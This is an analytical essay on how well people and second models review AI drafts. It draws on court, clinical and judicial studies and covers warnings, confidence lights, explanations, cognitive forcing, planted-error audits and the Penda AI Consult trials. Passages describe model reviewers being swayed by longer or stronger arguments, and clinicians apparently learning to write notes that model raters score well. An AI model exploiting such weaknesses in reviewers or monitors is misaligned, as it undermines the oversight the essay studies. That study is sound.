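The researchers audited 188 judgments that the court had granted to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. The court should have refused 4% of them outright, for example because the company had sued too late. It should have awarded less money in 10% and made the company amend its papers first in 32%. About half of the cases came from a sample of 92 requests, all of which the court had granted, including six with defects that ruled out a judgment. The researchers estimate that Los Angeles alone may enter more than a thousand wrong judgments of this kind a year.

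None of this involved a language model. The court staff here had too little time to review well, though courts often treat review by their own staff as safe and AI as a possible threat to it.

The researchers built a tool with the court's judges and attorneys. It runs on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. For each of seven requirements, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and cites the passages it relied on. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, gave the tool to a random half of them, and had each student review 12 cases in at most ten minutes each. Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster.

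| Requirement | Student alone | Model alone | Student with model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of last payment, and whether the company sued in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average of all seven requirements | 88% | 93% | 94% |

Students were over five points more accurate with the model than without it, but only about one point more accurate than the model alone, and that one-point difference was not statistically significant. Students using the model did worse than the model alone at judging whether the amount requested matched the original complaint. The researchers report that students caught most of the model's mistakes. If so, they must also have rejected enough correct recommendations to cancel out most of the benefit.

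When checking the requested amounts, students with the tool were barely more accurate overall than students without it, but they caught 17 of the 18 invalid requests, compared with 11 of 18. Nearly all of their remaining mistakes were rejections of valid requests. A company can refile if its valid request is rejected, but if an invalid request is approved, a debtor who never appeared may have the extra money taken from his wages.

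The tool saved about 13 seconds per requirement. If the seven requirements took all of the students' time, those with the tool needed a little over four minutes a case and those without it nearly six. The students with the tool therefore worked at roughly the current pace of the court's attorneys, with far more accurate results than the audit found. But every student followed an explicit checklist on the study's website, which the court's standard procedure doesn't include, and even the students without the tool rejected more bad requests than the court had.

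The small differences in the table also depend on the answer key. Trained research assistants made the key, deciding each answer by a majority vote of three. Two assistants agreed on the requested amounts in only 90% of cases, so a two-point gap between the team and the model could partly reflect mistakes in the key. The study lasted four hours, which is too short to show whether people check less after months of good recommendations. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court.

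This is a strong case for giving the court's attorneys the tool, but much weaker evidence that they would make the tool's decisions more accurate.

### Doctors and diagnoses

The best-known evidence that doctors can fail to benefit from a good model's advice is a 2024 study in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them had their usual sources, and a random half also had GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The adjusted difference between the two groups of doctors was 2 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8, so GPT-4 may have helped modestly or not at all.

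Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors had written poor prompts, anchored on their own first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* later examined chat logs from two trials. Some doctors pasted in the whole case and others typed short queries, but neither approach was associated with higher scores. The amount of information doctors gave the model therefore doesn't seem to explain much about their scores.

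The result also doesn't hold for every medical task. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, but took about two minutes longer per case.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to make a decision. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were more promising for creating content and for tasks where people outperformed the AI. All of these experiments predate today's models, and the number of tasks on which people do better has been shrinking since.

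Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to improve how clinicians and GPT-4 perform together. They instructed the model to compare its analysis with the clinician's, list points of agreement and disagreement, and criticise each diagnosis. Seventy clinicians worked on the same cases Goh and colleagues used. Some read the model's analysis before giving their own, while others answered first and then revised.

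In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin disease. After answering, the doctors saw the answers and sources from a system running on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model, and could change their own answers.

| Trial | Doctors alone | Model alone | Doctors with model |
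| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 doctors, GPT-4 (2024; medians) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| 70 clinicians, model goes first | 75% | 87% | 85% |
| 70 clinicians, clinician goes first | 75% | 87% | 82% |
| 46 doctors, skin disease | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

The newer trials show much larger benefits to doctors than Goh and colleagues found, but the model alone still has the highest score in every row. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, it led the assisted clinicians by two to five points, which was not statistically significant. They graded only 30 answers from the model alone, too few to establish a difference that small.

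Everett and colleagues credit the improvement since 2024 to their design. They may be right, but their participants also had more experience with AI. 8% had never used a generative model, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. A fair test of the design would randomly assign some clinicians to use the ordinary chatbot instead.

When the clinician went first, the model's advice raised scores on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. The model could see the clinician's answer, and this affected its output even though the researchers had told it to ignore that answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list of diagnoses included all three of the clinician's in 48% of cases when the clinician had gone first, and in 3% when the model had. Forming a view first may therefore protect a doctor from anchoring on the model, but the second opinion she receives may be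 influenced by her own.

### How the doctors added errors

Chanda and colleagues published enough detail to apply the formula for residual error. The 46 doctors made 736 decisions. The counts imply that the model's answer was wrong in 92 of them, so *e* is 12.5%. The doctors' final answers were right in 31 of those 92 cases, which makes *d* 33.7%. In the 644 cases where the model was right, the doctors' final answers were wrong 67 times, so *f* is 10.4%. Therefore

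residual error = 0.125 × (1 − 0.337) + 0.875 × 0.104 ≈ 0.174

The doctors' changes raised the number of wrong answers from 92 to 128. They would have improved on the model only if it had been wrong more than *f*/(*d* + *f*), or about 24%, of the time. Without the model, the doctors were wrong 29% of the time, so they did much better with it, even though they made its answers worse overall.

In 61 of the 67 cases in this trial where a doctor "spoiled" the model's right answer, the doctor had started with a wrong answer and didn't switch to the model's right one. Doctors abandoned a right answer for the model's wrong one less often, in 17 cases. In 15 of those, they had judged that at least one of the model's citations supported the wrong answer.

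A better model would make the problem worse if doctors reviewed its answers in the same way. GPT-5 was wrong about 7% of the time on a larger set of similar questions. With the same *d* and *f*, review would raise that error rate to about 14%. Doctors might learn to trust a better model more, which would reduce *f*, but they would probably also catch fewer of its errors.

These were exam questions with one correct answer. Several doctors often saw the same question, so the 92 errors came from a smaller number of mistakes by the model. The exact break-even point would differ for another set of questions, but the result still contradicts the common assumption that a qualified reviewer can only help.

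### Judges, precedent and sympathy

In law, the experiments mostly compare judges with models rather than test judges who review a model's draft. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 American federal judges. A precedent supported the conviction in some versions and weighed against it in others. The defendant either regretted the war and worked for reconciliation or publicly mocked the tribunal, a difference with no legal bearing on his guilt.

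When precedent supported convicting a sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs. Only 40% of the judges did so, compared with 91% of the law students. Overall, GPT-4o and the students followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges did roughly the reverse. Among newer models, Gemini 3 Pro ignored sympathy, but Llama 4 Scout responded to it.

In a second experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a more ordinary case and asked which state's law applied to a car accident. One state capped the injured woman's damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, while the other allowed the full $750,000. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, whereas 61 federal judges had done so only 52% of the time. Sympathy for a party made no significant difference to GPT-5's choices or, this time, to the judges'.

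The judges' low score of 52% combines results under two kinds of law. Some judges had to apply a fixed rule, the law of the state where the accident happened. Others had to apply a flexible standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. With each version of the case weighted equally, judges reached the expected answer about 77% of the time under the rule and 45% under the standard. Posner and Saran doubt that judges who departed from the expected answer under the standard were necessarily wrong. The judges also applied the cap less often than the law required, perhaps because they thought it unjust to a badly injured woman.

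This makes the residual error hard to calculate for rulings, though not for invented citations, which are clearly wrong. If a judge overrules GPT-5's draft to avoid the cap, someone who thinks judges should follow the law as written will say the judge spoiled a right output, while someone who thinks the flexible standard leaves room for justice will say the judge corrected a wrong one. Whether the judge makes the drafts better or worse depends on which of them is right.

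Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like law students. This doesn't quite follow, since students could be better at applying precedent and worse at the rest of the job, though the rest is a large part of it. In both experiments the facts were settled and each side had filed a competent brief, whereas a trial judge may have to decide which witness to believe, or help someone without a lawyer explain what happened.

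When models judge cases, they seem too easily swayed by the stronger advocate. For *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the original judges had disagreed. They had stronger and weaker models write arguments for opposing sides and other models decide. According to The Irish Times' *AI ‘judges’ can be ‘very persuadable’, study finds*, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, depending on the model that judged, compared with the half or so expected if skill made no difference. In the most lopsided match-ups, it won more than 90%.

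A judge should be open to a good argument, and human judges can surely be swayed by a skilled lawyer. Suttle and Lillis used only models as judges in these contests, so their results don't show that models are easier to sway than people. They do suggest a limit to review, because a human judge who reads the same two briefs as the model may be misled by the same argument. The party with the better lawyer or model would then have an advantage with both the model and the judge.

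### When judges override risk scores

Researchers know much more about how judges respond to risk scores. These scores usually come from simple statistical formulas, not language models, and use facts such as age and criminal record to estimate whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research and warn that a score can predict better than judges do without improving their decisions.

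In the first randomised field trial, of 1,891 cases, judges followed the score's recommendation about 70% of the time. Their rates of wrongly predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the score. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing score fell over time. Neither finding looks like blind deference, although judges can still follow a score in the cases where it is wrong.

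Whether judges should override a score depends on the judge and the score. One simulation found that following an algorithm's release recommendations could have cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. A study of a widely used pretrial score found that judges alone misclassified fewer cases than the score's recommendations would have. In a study of 62 judges, some beat the algorithm and others did worse. Those who beat it appeared to make good use of information the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, even though that predicted little.

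### What the test scores leave out

The medical trials gave the doctor and the model the same written case, with the important facts already in it. This removes a reviewer's biggest potential advantage, knowing something the model doesn't. The nurse with the ibuprofen draft could protect the patient by opening the laboratory results, even if she knew less about painkillers than the model. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that real clinicians have to gather information by talking to patients and examining them, and that neat written cases may favour a model trained on similar text.

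The trials may therefore underestimate reviewers, but only those who have the extra facts and use them well. As the bail judges show, extra information can also make a decision worse. A better experiment would give the model the same extract that the clinic's software sends it, and give the reviewer the full record and only as much time as she has at work.

Average accuracy also doesn't show whether everyone makes the same mistakes. Suppose doctors and a model are each wrong for 5% of patients. If two doctors' errors were independent, a patient who saw both would get two wrong answers only 0.25% of the time. A patient who went to two clinics using the same model could get the same wrong answer at both. Real doctors share some errors too, because they learn from the same textbooks and find the same cases difficult, but their habits differ.

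People can be useful as a check even when they are less accurate than the model, because they make different errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining several people and several models did best for this reason. The study combined separate diagnoses, however, and a doctor who reviews a case starting from the model's answer may lose the independence that made her useful.

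The Los Angeles tool could repeat an error on an even larger scale. If it misread a common form, it could make the same mistake in thousands of cases, while an attorney who misreads one file harms one debtor. The researchers checked for one such error by changing defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender, and the tool's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. They could not test for every misreading in advance. Once the court found an error, it could correct the tool for all later cases, but an attorney who spends four minutes on each file is unlikely to notice a pattern across thousands of them.

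## Can training, interfaces and workflows make review better?

Institutions can make review better, but the easiest changes are the least dependable. A warning takes seconds to read and has had mixed results. A more demanding change is to have a clinician do the work and a language model check it. In the largest tests of this approach, clinicians made better decisions, but patients' health did not clearly improve.

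Training alone seems to be a weak safeguard against wrong advice. The doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had 20 hours of AI training and still scored 14 points lower when half the cases came with wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so training may have prevented a larger drop. The course for Pakistani judges changed what they asked the model to do, but nobody tested whether it helped them catch errors.

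### Warnings

Warnings about AI error are meant to make reviewers check cases themselves. Vicente and Matute (2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*) tested this in three experiments with students and online volunteers, who had to decide whether tissue samples showed an invented disease. A sample counted as diseased if it had more cells of one colour than the other. A fictitious AI system labelled 60 samples and mislabelled one kind of sample all ten times it appeared.

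The table shows how often participants misclassified those ten samples.

| Experiment | No warning | Warning | No AI labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: 175 students | 29% | 13% if told "20% wrong"; 20% if told "80% correct" | – |
| 2: 198 volunteers | About 30% | 17% | – |
| 3: 243 volunteers | 35% | 32% | 4% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating a system's error rate instead of its accuracy. This seems sensible, but the difference in results between the two wordings was not statistically significant in the first experiment. The second and third experiments used the same general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. It nearly halved the errors in one and made almost no difference in the other.

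Participants who never saw the AI's labels did far better than those who did. In the third experiment, most of those with labels noticed that some were wrong, and they put the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Like Skitka's student pilots, they knew roughly how unreliable the system was and followed it anyway. Doctors may respond differently, because the participants were doing a task they could easily do without help and weren't responsible for a patient. A warning is so easy to add that a hospital may as well include one, but it shouldn't count the warning as a safeguard.

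### Confidence signals

A confidence signal marks individual outputs as more or less likely to be wrong. It is meant to show a nurse which of today's 80 drafts to worry about, which a general warning doesn't do.

The best test is a June 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors who had completed AI training each worked on six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. A randomly chosen half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a coloured light and a numerical rating for each piece of advice.

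According to the trial's registration, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the advice, and the software averaged the ratings to set the light's colour. It was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if the average was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%, though even a green light came with a warning.

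Doctors with the lights scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the drop in doctors' scores that wrong advice caused in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different models. The session was planned to last about 75 minutes, or more than 12 minutes a case. A reviewer with one minute could still read the lights, which takes only a moment, but may not have time to do much about a red one.

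The overall score doesn't show what doctors do when the light is wrong. A missing red light could do real harm, because a reviewer who learns to concentrate on red drafts will probably look less carefully at the others. Suppose she catches 60% of errors without any lights. With them, she catches 90% of the errors marked red but only 30% of the rest. If the lights mark a share *s* of all errors, she catches

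0.9*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*)

If the lights mark 80% of errors, she catches 78%, up from 60% without them. If they mark half, she still catches 60%, and if they mark 30%, she catches only 48% and would do better without them.

The trial probably overstates how well the lights work in this respect. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so a competent model had a good chance of detecting them. In a real clinic the errors would be ChatGPT's own, and one of the three models rating the advice was GPT-5.1, which may well assign high confidence to its own mistakes. The other two may share some of those mistakes, just as the models that marked British essays had tendencies in common. Requiring 100% confidence for a green light reduces the risk of false reassurance, but it could also turn most drafts orange, which would give the nurse very little information.

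A model can also express doubt in its text. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on an answer when the model states its uncertainty in the first person. This has the same weakness, since the model has to express doubt about the answers that are likely to be wrong.

### Reasons and sources

Reviewers might catch more errors if the model explained itself. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to each diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without a model, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three forms.

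| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's answer was right | Gain over radiologists without AI | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked, with reasons | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
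| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges show how often radiologists followed the diagnosis when the accompanying explanation was right and when it was wrong.

The last column shows that radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning followed its wrong answers about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. This doesn't support very well Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that such reasoning helps doctors notice the model's mistakes. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did follow right answers slightly more often, and they also received more right answers, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it more accurate.

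The researchers tried to separate the effect of showing the model's reasoning from the effect of the model being right. The reasoning still helped in one analysis that adjusted for whether the model was right. When they kept only the cases in which all three forms of advice were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage was no longer statistically significant, though this also removed the cases where the form of the advice mattered most. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

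The ranked list did the most damage, even though it resembles how doctors are taught to think and its five options might be expected to encourage more doubt than a single answer. When a wrong diagnosis headed the list, radiologists usually chose it. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it. Only a handful of cases had wrong answers, so the exact percentages could easily change with a different set of cases.

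An explanation can persuade a reviewer without giving her anything to check. The ibuprofen draft could have come with three reasons: that short courses are safe for most adults, that food protects the stomach, and that the patient has no history of ulcers. All three could be true, but none would have led the nurse to the blood test. She would have spent another twenty seconds reading and become more confident in the draft.

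*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) summarises the argument behind this finding, that people who accept a wrong answer have often weighed the effort of checking against the ease of saying yes. If so, designers should make answers easy to check, and a longer explanation can add to the effort.

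A link to the source may help reviewers more than the model's stated reason for its answer. A judge can compare a quotation with the original in seconds if the link opens at the right paragraph. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a question-answering experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the responses listed sources. The responses didn't explain how each source supported the answer, so readers had to work that out themselves. The students in the Los Angeles default-judgment study had less to work out because their tool pointed to the passages it had used.

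Sources can mislead reviewers too. Most of the doctors who gave up a right answer in the skin-disease trial thought a citation supported the wrong one. A model also can't cite information it never received. The blood test wasn't in the extract, so even a draft with perfect citations would have been dangerous. The patient would have been safer if the clinic's software had shown her latest kidney results beside every draft about medicines, whether or not the model had used them.

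There is less evidence from schools. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, registered an experiment in which about 1,500 teachers would see no suggested grade, a suggested grade, or a suggested grade with a one-sentence reason. Some of the suggestions would be wrong, so the results should show whether a reason helps teachers reject a bad grade or just makes them more willing to accept it.

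### Deciding before seeing the draft

Several American judges decide a case before they let a tool draft the ruling. Software can enforce the same order by hiding the model's answer until the reviewer has entered her own. Researchers call this a form of cognitive forcing, any step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, with examples such as checklists and a pause to consider another diagnosis.

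A reviewer who has written "no, the patient's kidneys are too weak" before reading the model's draft can see at once where the draft disagrees, so she doesn't have to search a fluent paragraph for an error. According to *AI Watchdog*, cognitive forcing, which includes steps like answering first, reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in experiments where people make one decision at a time.

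Forcing doesn't work everywhere. The same paper mentions an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing all failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse. Reviewers who must type an answer before they see the draft can also do so carelessly.

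Deciding before seeing the model's advice can also make a reviewer benefit less from it when it is good. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered before seeing the model's analysis scored slightly lower than those who saw it first. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions from older diagnostic software helped doctors most before they had formed a view and hardly at all afterwards. People anchor on their own first ideas as well as on a machine's. Deciding first therefore makes most sense where the reviewer is good at the task or the model's mistakes would be serious.

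Busy staff have good reasons to resist cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. A nurse whose clinic bought the software to save time now has to answer each question herself before seeing the software's answer, and the two will usually agree.

The time needed to catch each extra error depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that entering a short answer takes a reviewer 30 seconds per draft and raises the share of errors she catches from 30% to 60%. Over 1,000 drafts, this takes 500 minutes. If 5% of the drafts are wrong, she catches 15 more errors, at 33 minutes each. If 1% are wrong, she catches three more, at nearly three hours each. That may be well worth the time for a dangerous drug but far too long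 for an appointment reminder, so a clinic could require the short answer only for messages about medicines, chest pain and the like.

### The clinician works and the model checks

A clinic can keep clinicians from anchoring on a model's draft by having the model check their work instead of drafting it. At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, clinical officers see the patient, write the notes and choose the treatment. They have three years of training and a supervised internship, and clinical officers handle most primary care in Kenya. A tool called AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o during the studies, reads the notes in the background and interrupts only if it finds something seriously wrong.

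The software sends the notes to the model each time the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert covers the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but she can still keep her decision. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert advised her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

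*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool, which Penda had assigned to clinicians at random within each clinic. Independent doctors read the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. They found 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment among clinicians with the tool. That is about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits, and one treatment error in every 14.

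The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without, which works out to roughly 48 extra minutes of a clinician's time for each treatment error avoided, though the extra time also led to better diagnoses and fuller histories. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The raters saw only the notes, which were longer with the tool, so some of the apparent improvement could reflect better writing rather than better care.

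Installing the software was not enough. An earlier version gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The new version interrupted them, but many ignored it. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left a red alert unresolved at the end of a visit almost as often as those who couldn't. During that month, an infant with a fever and low oxygen died after the model had issued several red alerts advising oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the alerts weren't yet reliably visible.

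Penda made the software faster, appointed a colleague in each clinic to coach the others, and showed clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with a red alert then fell to about 20%, while it stayed near 40% for clinicians without the tool. The tool reduced treatment errors by 4% before these changes, which was not statistically significant, and by 13% after them. Much of the benefit therefore seems to depend on management, so another hospital that only buys the software may benefit less.

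The colours also show how far a reviewer should trust a green light.

| Model's last signal | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |

A red signal is clearly a stronger sign of a treatment error than a green one, but the raters still found treatment errors in a third of the visits that ended in green. For decisions about tests, the colours had no clear relation to errors. Some of these "errors" are differences of opinion, since two doctors rating the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance. Even so, a clinic that stopped reviewing visits marked green would miss many errors.

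A later randomised trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed 9,691 of Penda's patients for two weeks to see whether they got better. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were instead 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore can't show whether the tool helped patients, though it makes a large effect unlikely. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

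Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits judged that the clinicians' decisions improved. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the large amount of extra time needed in the first study may be avoidable. The tool cost only four cents a patient.

The experts then examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate and about 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the alerts and partly followed another 57.3%. The experts thought the clinicians' response was unjustified 71.6% of the time. Reversing the roles removed the risk that clinicians would approve a bad draft, but created a risk that they would disregard good advice.

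The clinicians may have been tired of alerts. Njeri told NPR that she finds the advice helpful about half the time. During development, Penda had to relax the rules for missing details in a patient's history because they produced too many red alerts. It also had to fix a fault that made one alert set off another. Clinicians stop reading alerts when the threshold is too low, but setting it too high leaves real errors unflagged.

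I find this remedy the most persuasive, mainly because it was tested on real patients and clinicians still do all of the thinking. But it doesn't save them any drafting, so a hospital that wants a language model to answer its messages can't get the same protection unless its nurses go back to writing the replies.

### The model takes the history and a doctor approves the plan

Google researchers have proposed a different division of work in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025). Their system, g-AMIE, interviews the patient but may not give individual medical advice. It writes up the history and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care doctor later opens these in an interface called a "clinician cockpit" and authorises the diagnosis and plan.

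This is real review before effect, since the patient gets no advice until the doctor has approved it. The doctor also doesn't have to be there during the conversation, so she can review several cases together when she has time. The researchers tested the system with actors as patients and focused mainly on the quality of the final, approved consultations. Their results show how well the whole arrangement works, but not how many of the model's errors the doctors caught.

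The doctor still starts from a draft. She also depends on the model to ask the right questions, and a neatly written history doesn't show which ones it missed. For the nauseated woman in the Dartmouth study, the outcome might have depended on whether the model had asked about pregnancy. It would help to let the doctor send the patient a question before deciding, and to show her the conversation itself.

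*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where a chatbot prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. The researchers tested whether software could tell the specialists' notes on these patients from notes on patients without the chatbot, and it did little better than chance. This is somewhat reassuring, because the doctors were evidently not pasting in the chatbot's assessments. But the assessments could still have influenced them, and comparing the notes can't show whether the doctors would have noticed a wrong one.

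### Testing the reviewers

Adding drafts with planted errors to those a hospital's nurses normally review would show how many of the planted errors they catch. It might also keep the nurses alert, because errors would be more common. If 10 of every 1,000 real drafts are wrong, adding 10 with planted errors doubles the number of wrong drafts but increases the workload by only 1%.

Planting errors to test reviewers takes a while to produce useful results. If nurses catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. A nurse who sees two a week would need almost six months to see 50, so a clinic should pool results across nurses and use them to judge the review process rather than individual nurses. The planted errors also have to resemble the ones that matter. Misspelled drug names are easy to plant and spot, but a nurse who catches all of them may still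 not notice when a draft leaves out a question about pregnancy.

Audits of ordinary work can supplement the planted errors. For example, Penda's count of unresolved red alerts takes little work, because the software calculates it for every visit. Managers used it to see which clinicians needed coaching, though those with the most unresolved alerts slipped back towards the end of the study. A clinician can also clear an alert by rewording her notes without changing the treatment, so somebody has to read a sample of the cases.

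Small audits can miss rare unsafe outputs. Before expanding the tool, Penda reviewed 100 outputs from the earlier version and found none unsafe. In the later trial, the experts rated 1.1% of the red alerts as clearly unsafe and inappropriate. The two reviews covered different versions and different kinds of output, but even at a true rate of 1.1%, an audit of 100 outputs would find no unsafe ones about a third of the time.

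Limiting caseloads is the most obvious remedy and seems to be the least tested. Lijo's formula gives a rough idea of the benefit. With Lijo's illustrative figures, a reviewer finds 18% of errors with one minute per draft and 45% with three minutes. But the extra time would cut the number of drafts each reviewer checks in six hours a day from 360 to 120, so the clinic would need three times as many reviewers. Managers who have just bought software to reduce staff costs are unlikely to welcome this. Without some limit, though, the other remedies may not last, because a nurse who is behind can click past a warning, a coloured light or a request for her own answer.

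### A second model as reviewer

A second language model can check every draft in seconds and isn't subject to boredom. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in this role. Each had to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models saw customer reviews that always included the evidence of any error. In some versions, the recommendation came with a detailed account of how carefully another model had checked it.

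Across 4,551 judgments, the reviewing models caught at least 99% of the errors on average, however impressive the account was. But they also rejected many sound recommendations, and more so as the account got longer. The worst model's false rejection rate rose from 58% to 96%. The problem was concentrated in three open-weight models, while two Claude models barely changed. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described sharply reduced the problem.

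False alarms matter less if the second model is used only to choose which drafts a person should read. Suppose 10 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. If the model catches nearly all the errors but wrongly flags 58% of sound drafts, the nurse would get about 584 drafts, of which 1.7% would be wrong, hardly more than the original 1%. If it wrongly flagged only 5% of sound drafts, she would get about 60, and one in six would be wrong. She could then spend far longer on each draft, and errors would be common enough that she would keep expecting them.

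The near-perfect detection depends on the evidence being visible. A second model that received the same extract as the first would have approved the ibuprofen, so the clinic should give it the full record. Chen and colleagues list other known biases in models that judge text. These models can be swayed by the order of the options or the length of an answer, prefer text like their own, and agree too readily with a view somebody has stated.

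In the Penda study, doctors' ratings showed a 13% reduction in treatment errors with AI Consult, while GPT-4.1's ratings, based on the same kind of form, showed a 22% reduction. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that after weeks of satisfying one OpenAI model's checks, clinicians may have learned to write notes that another would rate favorably. The models' ratings agreed with individual doctors' ratings slightly more than the doctors' ratings agreed with one another, so the models were still useful as raters. But a hospital that uses one model to draft, a second to review and a third to measure the results needs people to check at least some cases independently.

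### Do reviewers lose the ability to do the work?

A nurse who approves drafts for years may lose the skill she needs to review them, which would undermine every remedy that relies on her knowledge. The evidence so far is limited, and the findings vary with how people use the AI.

Agweyu and colleagues cite Budzyń and colleagues (2025), the best-known clinical study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies. After the doctors had become used to the AI, they found fewer precancerous growths than before in examinations they did without it. The system marked suspicious areas on a video and was not a language model. The study was observational, so other changes at the hospitals may explain part of the decline.

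Vicente and Matute switched off the AI labels at the end of each experiment and had participants classify more samples alone. In the third experiment, people who had worked with the labels and received no warning misclassified 24% of the samples that the AI had always got wrong, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never seen any labels. The warning seems to have helped more after the labels were removed than while they were shown. Participants had picked up the AI's mistake rather than forgotten a skill, since the rule took a minute to learn and they still classified most other samples correctly. A teacher who approves hundreds of grades from a model biased toward long essays could similarly acquire that bias.

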